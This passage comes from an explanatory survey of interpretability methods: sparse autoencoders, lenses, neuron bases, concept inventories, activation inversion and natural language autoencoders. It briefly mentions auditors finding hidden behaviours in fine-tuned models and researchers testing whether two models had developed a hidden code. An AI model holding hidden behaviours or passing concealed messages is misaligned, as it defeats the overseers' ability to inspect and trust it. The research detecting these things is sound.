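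Gong and colleagues tested Concept Lens on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,400 prompts that required an unstated concept several tokens long. The right concept reached the top ten in at least one middle layer in 36.6% of cases with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Much of this gap comes from the template lens's word list, which contained only 25.7% of the right answers. The main difficulty for both methods is finding the candidates. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates, Concept Lens with the J-lens succeeded in 80–99% of cases, depending on the model, and the template lens in 68–81%.

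Since the model sees the prompt again when it proposes candidates, it could guess a concept that the activation doesn't contain. The scoring step guards against this. When the researchers kept the candidates fixed and substituted the activation from a paired prompt, the ranking shifted towards that prompt's concept. Swapping the new vectors also moved the paired prompt's answer into the top ten in 28–61% of trials, compared with 7–28% for template vectors and at most 5% for random ones. The method can propose only concepts that the model can put into words, and it has to start from a token that an existing lens has ranked.

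## Learning a dictionary without labels

Labelled examples give one direction at a time, and lenses find only concepts that the model can put into words. Dictionary learning needs neither labels nor words. It takes millions of activations and looks for a set of directions such that a weighted sum of a few of them comes close to any activation. Researchers hope that these directions are the concepts the model uses, and most look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

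### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Researchers train it on activations from one place in a language model, and the language model's own weights stay fixed. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, described the version that most later work modifies. For an activation h, the encoder computes one number per latent:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(h − b) + cᵢ)

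where wᵢ is the latent's encoder vector, cᵢ is its bias, b is an offset that all the latents share, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a unit vector. Training adjusts all these vectors and offsets to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes most of the f's to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The decoder vectors need a fixed length because otherwise doubling every d and halving every f would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

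Suppose activations have two entries and the model uses three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), 120 degrees apart. Let the encoder and decoder vectors both equal these directions, with all offsets at zero. An activation with 2 units of the first concept is (2, 0). Its dot products with the encoder vectors are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. Three concepts fit into two dimensions here because ReLU removes the interference. But if the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, they interfere with each other. The encoder outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. Because of this interference, SAEs depend on sparsity, as superposition does.

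Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and found that more data made the latents seem sharper and easier to interpret.

### Which vector is the concept direction

Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The decoder vector is the concept direction, because the reconstruction adds that vector multiplied by the latent's value. The encoder vector measures how much of the concept is present, so it has to cancel out the contributions of other concepts.

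In the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", the representation vectors are the ideal decoder vectors, and the probe vectors are the ideal encoder vectors. A latent's encoder and decoder vectors would point the same way only if its concept were perpendicular to all the others. So the decoder vector is normally the better choice for steering with a latent or comparing it with a difference in means.

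### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty also shrinks the latents' activations. If a latent's direction is perpendicular to the others and its true amount is a, its share of the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. Every active latent's activation is therefore too low by λ/2, and any concept weaker than λ/2 gets an activation of zero.

Later designs change the activation rule to avoid this. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, which it learns during training. Readings above the threshold pass through unchanged and the rest become zero. Here is what each rule would do to four latents with true amounts of 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.2:

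| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |

TopK lets the researcher set the number of active latents, k, but it uses the same number for a full stop as for a word that carries much more meaning. JumpReLU lets the number vary, but its thresholds are harder to train because the number of active latents changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. BatchTopK compromises by keeping the largest readings across a batch of activations, so k is only an average.

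In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude that reconstruction quality alone isn't enough to rank these rules. BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but it had mixed results against JumpReLU in Gemma-2-2B when researchers measured how much the reconstructions harmed the model's predictions.

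### Size and sparsity

The researcher also chooses the number of latents and the average number active at once, called L0. SAEs commonly have 16 to 64 times as many latents as the activation has entries. For Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, a factor of 32 gives 73,728 latents, and L0 is typically about 80 to 320.

Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, so the weight count grows quickly with the number of latents. An SAE with about a million latents for this model has 2 × 2,304 × 1,048,576 weights, or nearly 5 billion, more than twice as many as the model itself.

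More latents and a higher L0 both improve reconstruction, so neither can be chosen by reconstruction quality alone. A higher L0 makes each activation harder to interpret, since a person has to make sense of 300 active latents instead of 50. It can also make the SAE learn the wrong directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known directions, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k at 20 but only 23.4% with k at 50. With real activations nobody knows the true number of active concepts, so it is probably safest to train several SAEs with different settings and check which findings hold across them.

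### Splitting, absorption and dead latents

Even a well-trained SAE can divide concepts in ways a person would not. Two of the common problems follow directly from the loss.

In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a general one. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) for "Monday" and (3, −1) for "Friday". A single "weekday" latent with direction (1, 0) reconstructs both as (3, 0), with a squared error of 1 and a penalty of 3λ. Two latents that point at the two days give no error and a penalty of about 3.16λ per activation. Keeping the general latent and adding a specific one for each day also gives no error, but the penalty is 4λ. With λ = 1, and ignoring shrinkage, the total loss per activation is 4 for the general latent alone, 3.16 for the two day latents, and 4 for all three together, so an SAE with room for a second latent will tend to drop the general one. The number of latents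 that a concept splits into therefore depends on the size of the dictionary, and a search for a "weekday" latent may fail in a large SAE after succeeding in a small one.

In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some examples of its concept. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures "bird" and the second measures "penguin", so that the word "sparrow" has the activation (1, 0) and "penguin" has (1, 1). Using both latents for "penguin" incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the penguin latent instead points along (1, 1), it can reconstruct the activation alone at a strength of 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. The bird latent then needs an encoder vector such as (1, −1), which gives 1 for "sparrow" and 0 for "penguin". A researcher who looked at the texts that activate the bird latent most would see only birds and might never notice that it misses penguins. Lamsiyah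 and colleagues point out that an inactive latent is not evidence that the information is absent.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training nested dictionaries together. For example, the first few hundred latents must reconstruct the activations without the rest. If the bird latent is in that group and the penguin latent isn't, the loss rises when the bird latent doesn't fire on "penguin".

Dead latents have a different cause. A latent learns only from activations that make it active, because ReLU has a gradient of zero otherwise. For example, a latent with the encoder vector (0.1, 0.1) and a bias of −5 needs an activation at least 35 units long to become active. If the data contain none, it will never change again. Bricken and colleagues checked regularly for such latents and reset their encoder vectors to match activations that the SAE was rebuilding badly. TopK SAEs often add a term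 to the loss for the same purpose. This problem is now mostly under control. In one set of SAEs from 2026, about 0.1% of latents were dead.

### Dictionaries that span layers

An ordinary SAE covers one layer, so a researcher who trains one per layer must work out which latents correspond across layers. A crosscoder avoids this by covering several layers at once. Each latent has a single strength shared by all the layers but a separate decoder vector for each. In the earlier example, the difference in means for plural nouns was (3, 4) at layer 10 and (8, 4) at layer 20. A crosscoder could represent both with one latent, and a decoder vector near zero at layer 5 would suggest that the model does not yet represent the concept there. A crosscoder can also cover two models instead of several layers. If a latent has a sizeable decoder vector for a fine-tuned model but not for the original, it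 may represent something that fine-tuning added.

A transcoder predicts the output of one part of the model, usually a feed-forward layer, from that part's input. Its latents therefore describe a step of computation. An SAE might show that a layer's output contains "Paris", while a transcoder latent that activates on "France" and "capital" and adds "Paris" to the output would also show what led to it. However, the transcoder only approximates the layer and might compute a similar output in a different way.

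### Building a dictionary from activations themselves

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, do without a trained encoder. They fill the dictionary with actual activations:

1. Start with some of the most common activations, each divided by its length.
2. Take a new activation and rebuild it from a fixed number of dictionary entries. Matching pursuit, a standard algorithm, picks the entry with the largest dot product, subtracts the projection onto it, and repeats with what is left.
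3. If the squared error exceeds a threshold, add the new activation to the dictionary.

Suppose the dictionary holds the cat and happy vectors, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the new activation is (2.6, 0.8). The dot products are 2.6 and 2.2, so the algorithm first subtracts 2.6 times the cat vector, which leaves (0, 0.8). It then subtracts 0.64 times the happy vector, which leaves a squared error of 0.23. If the threshold is 0.1, this error is too large, so the algorithm adds a new entry, (0.96, 0.29), even though 2 times the cat vector plus 1 times the happy vector equals the activation exactly. Refitting all the amounts after each choice would have given these amounts.

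ITDA needs about 1% of the data and time it takes to train an SAE, which made it practical for Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. On the small Pythia models, its reconstructions harmed predictions about as much as an SAE's or slightly more, but on Gemma 2 they were substantially worse. Each dictionary entry is labeled with the text and token it came from. Researchers can therefore compare two models by checking which texts and tokens appear in both dictionaries, even though the models' activations are not comparable.

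The label describes the entry only partly, because an activation at "Paris" contains the topic, grammar and tone as well as the city. The entry is therefore likely to mix several concepts. ITDA seems better suited to low-compute comparisons of models than to finding directions that each represent one concept.

### Tests against random networks

Dictionary quality is hard to judge because nobody has a list of the model's true concepts, so researchers rely on indirect measures. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. The cross-entropy score compares how much the model's predictions worsen when the reconstructions replace the activations with how much they worsen when the activations are set to zero. In automated interpretation, one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and a second uses the description to predict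 which other texts will activate it.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the SAEs trained on the random copies scored about as well as those trained on the original models, on both reconstruction and automated interpretation. In a control where every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, interpretation scores fell close to chance.

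The control suggests that a latent for "dogs" is easy to find and describe even in a random network because the word still starts from the same vector every time. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, whereas latents in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Growth with depth is what one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. So although the average scores don't show it, SAEs do find different kinds of latents in a trained model.

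The result also depends on scale. The gap between trained and random models was larger for small Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap in their one-layer model. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga blames automated interpretation more than SAEs. That explanation is reasonable for the interpretation scores, but it doesn't account for the similar reconstruction scores.

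In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover known directions from artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance. But JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all common ones, and TopK recovered 43%.

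This test is severe because random directions in 100 dimensions overlap by about 0.1, so 19 other active concepts add an error of roughly 0.44 to a reading of 1. When all the directions were equally common, TopK still recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200 with an explained variance of about 67%.

They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with one part held at or near random values. In the mildest version, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. With BatchTopK, this version scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. It also matched or beat the ordinary SAE at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

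However, this constraint still allows an SAE to learn a great deal. A vector equal to 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times a concept's direction satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. A random vector in 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02. The constrained SAE's good scores are therefore weak evidence that ordinary SAEs learn little.

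Completely freezing the decoder vectors is a cleaner test. It reduced explained variance for JumpReLU from 0.85 to 0.58 and fact-editing scores for BatchTopK from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, but the best single latent for a labelled concept was as accurate as in an ordinary SAE, at 0.70. The encoder could still learn in that version, but accuracy was 0.65 even with a random encoder, perhaps because some of the 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs as such.

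### Comparisons with ordinary probes

Another way to judge a dictionary is to test whether it beats simpler methods at a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used probing as the task. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each one, they ran Gemma-2-9B on the texts, found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those latents. As baselines, they trained five standard classifiers on the original activations.

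The researchers imitated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final test score. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes lowered the average test score slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help under harder conditions, since a probe has less scope to overfit with a few meaningful latents than with thousands of raw entries. They tried as few as two training examples, very unequal classes and wrong labels, and found no average gain in any of these conditions. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression.

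A post on this work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that lower reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness, though much work on new SAE designs had aimed mainly to improve reconstruction.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a single task in 2025. Lewis Smith, Sen Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on a different kind of request. A linear probe on the original activations scored an AUROC above 0.999. Probes on about five or more SAE latents did almost perfectly on data like the training set but transferred less well to the new requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some relevant information. The team made SAE research a lower priority,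 citing this result and other failures, including those on *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on which simple baselines beat SAEs.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. A latent for question marks separated the two classes well, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed the data before running the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. Still, Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws without SAEs, by looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe scored highest.

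Defenders of SAEs have replied that these are the wrong tasks for judging them. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the experiments don't show that the dictionaries are bad, because even a perfect SAE might not yield probes that generalise better. Marks thought a fairer test would be to have a person read the latents' descriptions and rule out the irrelevant latents. This can remove a misleading cue even when no labelled data isolate it.

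Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. If a researcher already knows the concept and has labels, a probe on the original activations has an advantage, because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation. A probe is of little use for a question like "Which concepts predict that people will click on a headline?", where the concept is the answer. An SAE offers thousands of candidates to test against the clicks. This distinction explains the pattern of results well, but probing experiments can't show whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than cheaper methods, such as asking a language model to compare the headlines.

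Large teams have moved away from the original goal of breaking a model down completely. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the DeepMind team's turn to methods that it can check on concrete safety tasks, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic. Researchers are still working on how to train SAEs, for example on designs that vary the number of active latents with the complexity of the input, or that give rare concepts more weight. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend separating four claims that earlier papers often merged: that an SAE recovers the true directions, that people can interpret them, that the model computes with them, and that they are useful.

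### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

A language model already contains something like a dictionary. Each neuron in a feed-forward part computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. The fixed vector plays the same role as a decoder vector. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000, and they need no further training. They also have no reconstruction error, because their outputs (plus a constant, in some models) sum exactly to what the feed-forward part adds.

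Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one neuron that responds only to French text and another that responds to six unrelated phrases. A neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Superposition is one explanation for neurons that respond to several concepts, but Bricken and colleagues showed that training for next-token prediction can favour such neurons even without it. Suppose that four equally common concepts, A to D, never occur together, that each determines a different next token, and that the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.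 If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron in layer 28 adds "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron would seem to mix two unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

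They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact. They interpreted the outputs with the J-lens, so the 1% figure may exclude mixtures that single tokens can't express.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a broader argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata had helped find some of the original examples of mixed neurons in image models and now thinks the field misread them. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats the two signs, or poles, separately. In Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures seem to be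 generalisations that grew step by step. For instance, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The 90% figure is rough, as Cammarata admits, because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. It still contrasts sharply with 2023, when Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their small model a score of 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Some of the change must come from better tools and larger models, and some from a more generous definition, since "one main job" allows for side jobs.

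In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that sends each token through a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Automated agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random texts, which are easy to rule out. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons mix concepts.

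How sparse neurons are depends on whether one counts the share or the number that a model needs for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a blog post by inneratom-ai (2026), measured the share in 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss in each. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A complete account of one token in a large model would therefore involve a great many neurons, even if each were easy to understand. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAEs, so trained dictionaries may have the same difficulty.

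Neurons also do reasonably well in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by reading their descriptions, top-activating texts and J-lens tokens. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

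These results make neurons sensible to try first, since the model already has them. But they cover only what the feed-forward layers add. When attention carries the information that "dogs" is plural to "slept", there may be no neuron at "slept" that represents it. An SAE trained on the residual stream could still find a direction for it.

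## Building a named inventory and decomposing activations

A dictionary becomes a concept inventory once its directions have names that people understand. Researchers can start from a list of names and compute a direction for each, or start from directions, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and name them. If they start from names, every entry stands for a concept a person chose, but the model may not use those concepts. Starting from directions stays closer to what the model does, though some directions may have no good name. With either kind of inventory, researchers can try to write an activation as a weighted sum of a few named concepts, and they can easily find a sum that fits, but finding the right one is much harder.

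### From names to directions

*PaCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) built an early, large inventory of this kind from the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English. GPT-4 wrote about 30 sentences for each word, more than 1.2 million in total, with passages from Wikipedia to add variety. The researchers ran these sentences through the 7 and 13 billion parameter Llama 2 chat models and computed a direction for every word at every layer, so each layer has its own dictionary.

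Related words had similar directions. The nearest neighbours of "love" included "affection" and "friendship", and countries formed a separate cluster from cities. This suggests that the directions capture meaning, though 30 sentences per word is a small sample. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, a difference in means from 30 examples per class would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.52 with the true direction.

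A word is also an imperfect stand-in for a concept, because it can have several meanings. Luo and colleagues argue that a large inventory reduces this problem. An activation for "killing time" should lie closer to "spend" and "time" than to "kill", so a decomposition should use those two. That is plausible, but it depends on the decomposition method selecting appropriate words.

Later inventories use more examples per concept. Wu and colleagues took concept names from descriptions of SAE latents in Gemma 2 models, had a language model write examples of each description, and computed new directions from the examples. The new directions don't depend on the latents, so each should match its description even if the description was wrong about the latent. The largest set has about 16,000 concepts, with 72 positive and 72 negative examples each. *MetaSteer* (2026) puts the cost at less than one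 cent per concept, or under $160 for the whole set. *HyperSteer* (2025) describes one of the methods Wu and colleagues used, which trains a separate vector for each concept to detect and steer it jointly.

PaCE's direct successor, *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (2026), covers models that accept images as well as text. Luo, Yang and colleagues took 15,661 concepts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and matched them with more than 400,000 captioned images. They computed a difference in means for each concept and initialised an SAE's decoder vectors with these directions. Training can move a decoder vector away from its original concept, so they labelled the latents afterwards by comparing them with the named directions. This combines the two routes, but the labels only sort latents into desirable and undesirable.

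The inventory can change with each question, because the Concept Lens of Gong and colleagues can compute a direction for any phrase on demand.

### From directions to names

To name a latent, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model, gather the passages on which the latent is most active, and ask a language model what the passages have in common. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) did this for an SAE with 36,864 latents, trained on the small model SmolLM2. They processed 1.7 million sentences and kept the 16 best passages for each latent. They then gave GPT-5 mini these passages, with the activating tokens marked, and had it write a short description of each latent.

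Some of the descriptions are clear, such as one for verbs like "click" in software instructions. Others are little more than lists, such as one that covers file extensions, abbreviations such as the "M" in "M.V.P.", and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". This latent may mix several concepts, or 16 passages may have been too few to show what the listed items have in common.

A name based on the passages that activate a direction most strongly can also be too narrow. For example, the top passages for the Golden Gate Bridge latent would not show that it also responds, more weakly, to other landmarks. And if the text collection has no good example of a concept, the top passage may activate the direction for some incidental reason.

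### Generating text for a direction

Activation inversion avoids this limit by training a model to write text that activates a given direction. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, started with a copy of the model they wanted to study, Qwen3.6-27B. They add the direction v to the copy's residual stream at a placeholder token, and the copy writes a short passage. The original model then reads the passage, which gets the score

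s = max over tokens t of cos(v, h(t)),

where h(t) is the activation at token t in layer 42. The researchers first trained the copy on pairs of directions and matching texts, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the score. Neither stage needs labels from people or from another language model.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the method on 512 latents from an SAE not used in training. The copy wrote eight passages per latent, and at least one passage activated the latent in 89% of cases. For about 30% of the latents, the best passage produced a stronger activation than anything in a collection of 10 million tokens. Writing more passages helped only a little, and 6.5% of the latents stayed inactive on all 64 attempts. Many of these latents were rare or depended on the position of a token. The method failed on 29% of latents for lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of those for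 topics. The researchers suggest that a direction alone may not contain enough information about the context in which such latents become active.

The generated text also helped identify directions computed from labelled examples. For each of 334 such directions, a judge (GPT-5.6 Sol) read eight passages and chose the concept from ten candidates. It was right 95.8% of the time with generated passages, 61.4% with the best passages from the collection, and 85.3% with a summary of the J-lens's top tokens. Choosing among ten candidates is much easier than naming a direction from scratch.

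Anyone can check a generated passage by running it through the original model to see whether it activates the direction. But this check doesn't show what to name the direction, since "The dogs slept" could activate a direction for dogs, plurals or sleep. The passages generated for one latent also tend to resemble each other. When a language model wrote descriptions from generated passages, the descriptions covered only 38% of the held-out passages that activated the latent, compared with 71% for descriptions written from ordinary text. The descriptions from generated passages were too specific, as "German shepherds" would be for a latent that responds to all dogs.

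### Natural language autoencoders

Another approach describes an activation in words without using an inventory. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models. A verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description of it. A reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖², on the theory that a description must contain most of what is in the activation if another model can rebuild the activation from it.

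The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the model under study. Because a fresh copy writes nonsense when given an activation, the researchers first trained both on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The NLA then explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80% by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions.

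In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit". To test whether this was a coincidence, the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and also replaced related words such as "carrots". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the steering succeeded only about half the time.

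NLA descriptions contain many false details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which a description included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared descriptions with the original texts and found that statements about a text's general theme were more accurate than specific ones. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to test any single statement reliably.

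They also checked whether the two models had developed a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Claims in a description about the model's reasoning are harder to verify because there is no text to compare them with. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Anthropic therefore recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming them with other methods.

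NLAs can still reveal more than a lens. De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared an NLA, the J-lens and their own method of generating passages on 92 factual prompts that required an unstated intermediate concept. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the concept for 81.5% of the prompts, and the generated passages mentioned it for 50.0%. The J-lens's top ten tokens included it for 20.7% at one layer, or 41.3% when pooled across eight layers. But the NLA's descriptions contained about four times as much text as the generated passages, so they had more chances to include the right word.

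An NLA generates about 500 tokens per activation, so describing one layer of a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million tokens. Its free-text descriptions also don't quantify how much of each concept is present, so an inventory is better suited to comparing thousands of activations.

### Checking a name

A good name lets a reader predict which texts will activate the latent. In a detection test, a judge reads the name and decides which held-out passages activate the latent. In a fuzzing test, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it. Fuzzing can distinguish a latent that activates on "dogs" from one that activates on the word after it, but detection may not.

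The judge is usually a language model, which may tend to answer yes regardless of the concept. To correct for this in one experiment, De Schamphelaere and colleagues repeated the question with an unrelated concept and subtracted the rate of yes answers it received.

Most latents are inactive on nearly all text, so a name can do well on a balanced test and still predict poorly. Suppose a latent is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge accepts 71% of active passages but also 1% of inactive ones. Out of 1,000 passages, the judge accepts on average about 0.7 active and 10 inactive passages, so only about one accepted passage in 15 activates the latent. The inactive passages in a test should include near misses, such as passages about wolves for a latent named "dogs", and the active passages should include weak activations as well as strong ones.

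If researchers start from names, they can run the check in reverse. They find or generate text that activates the direction and ask someone who doesn't know the direction's name to describe the text. A mismatch between the description and the name suggests a confound in the original examples, as does a mismatch between the direction's top J-lens tokens and its name.

### Browsing a large inventory

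An inventory of 40,000 entries, let alone several million, is too long to read entry by entry, so the most common tool is a searchable website. Neuronpedia (2026) announced in November that it had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. It also has a demonstration of NLAs.

Searching an inventory works when researchers know what they are looking for. To help them discover what else it contains, Marcílio-Jr and Eler built Concept Explorer, which turns each latent's description into a vector and arranges the vectors on a two-dimensional map. The top level shows a sample of representative latents, and choosing one reveals others with similar descriptions. In a cluster about punctuation, Marcílio-Jr and Eler found a rare latent for dashes and list markers. Latents far from any cluster may represent unusual concepts.

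The map positions latents by the similarity of their descriptions, not their directions. Two latents with similar descriptions appear side by side even if their directions are perpendicular, and a latent with a wrong description appears in the wrong place. The paper demonstrates the tool on one SAE but doesn't measure whether people find concepts faster with it than with search.

### Decomposing an activation

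Decomposition starts with an activation h and an inventory of m unit directions, and looks for amounts x such that

h ≈ x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₘvₘ,

with most of the amounts equal to zero. Projecting h onto each direction doesn't give these amounts, because the directions overlap. In the earlier example, a text with 2 units of "cat" and 1 unit of "happy" had the activation (2.6, 0.8). Now suppose that the inventory also contains a direction for "formal", and that the text isn't formal at all:

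v₁ = (1, 0) for cat, v₂ = (0, 1) for formal, v₃ = (0.6, 0.8) for happy,

h = 2v₁ + v₃ = (2.6, 0.8).

The projections are 2.6 for cat, 0.8 for formal and 2.2 for happy. The projection for formal is 0.8 even though that concept is absent, and the projection for happy is more than double the true amount.

One remedy is to choose a small set of directions and fit all their amounts at once. But an inventory of 40,000 directions contains about 8.5 × 10²⁰ sets of five. As *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) notes, trying every set isn't feasible, so researchers use a greedy procedure that adds one direction at a time.

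Matching pursuit, the method ITDA uses to build its dictionary, adds the direction with the largest dot product at each step. It never revises earlier amounts, and *Blended Matching Pursuit* (2019) points out that it can pick the same direction more than once. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the chosen amounts after every step, which solves both problems but takes more computation.

Gradient pursuit, the method behind the J-space results, is a compromise. It moves all the chosen amounts a single step towards the best fit instead of calculating that fit exactly. *Comparison of some commonly used algorithms for sparse signal reconstruction* (2019) gives the update. If r is the remainder and g contains its dot products with the chosen directions, the amounts change by ag, where

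a = r·c / ‖c‖² and c = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + …,

with the sum running over the chosen directions. This value of a reduces the error as much as any step in that direction can.

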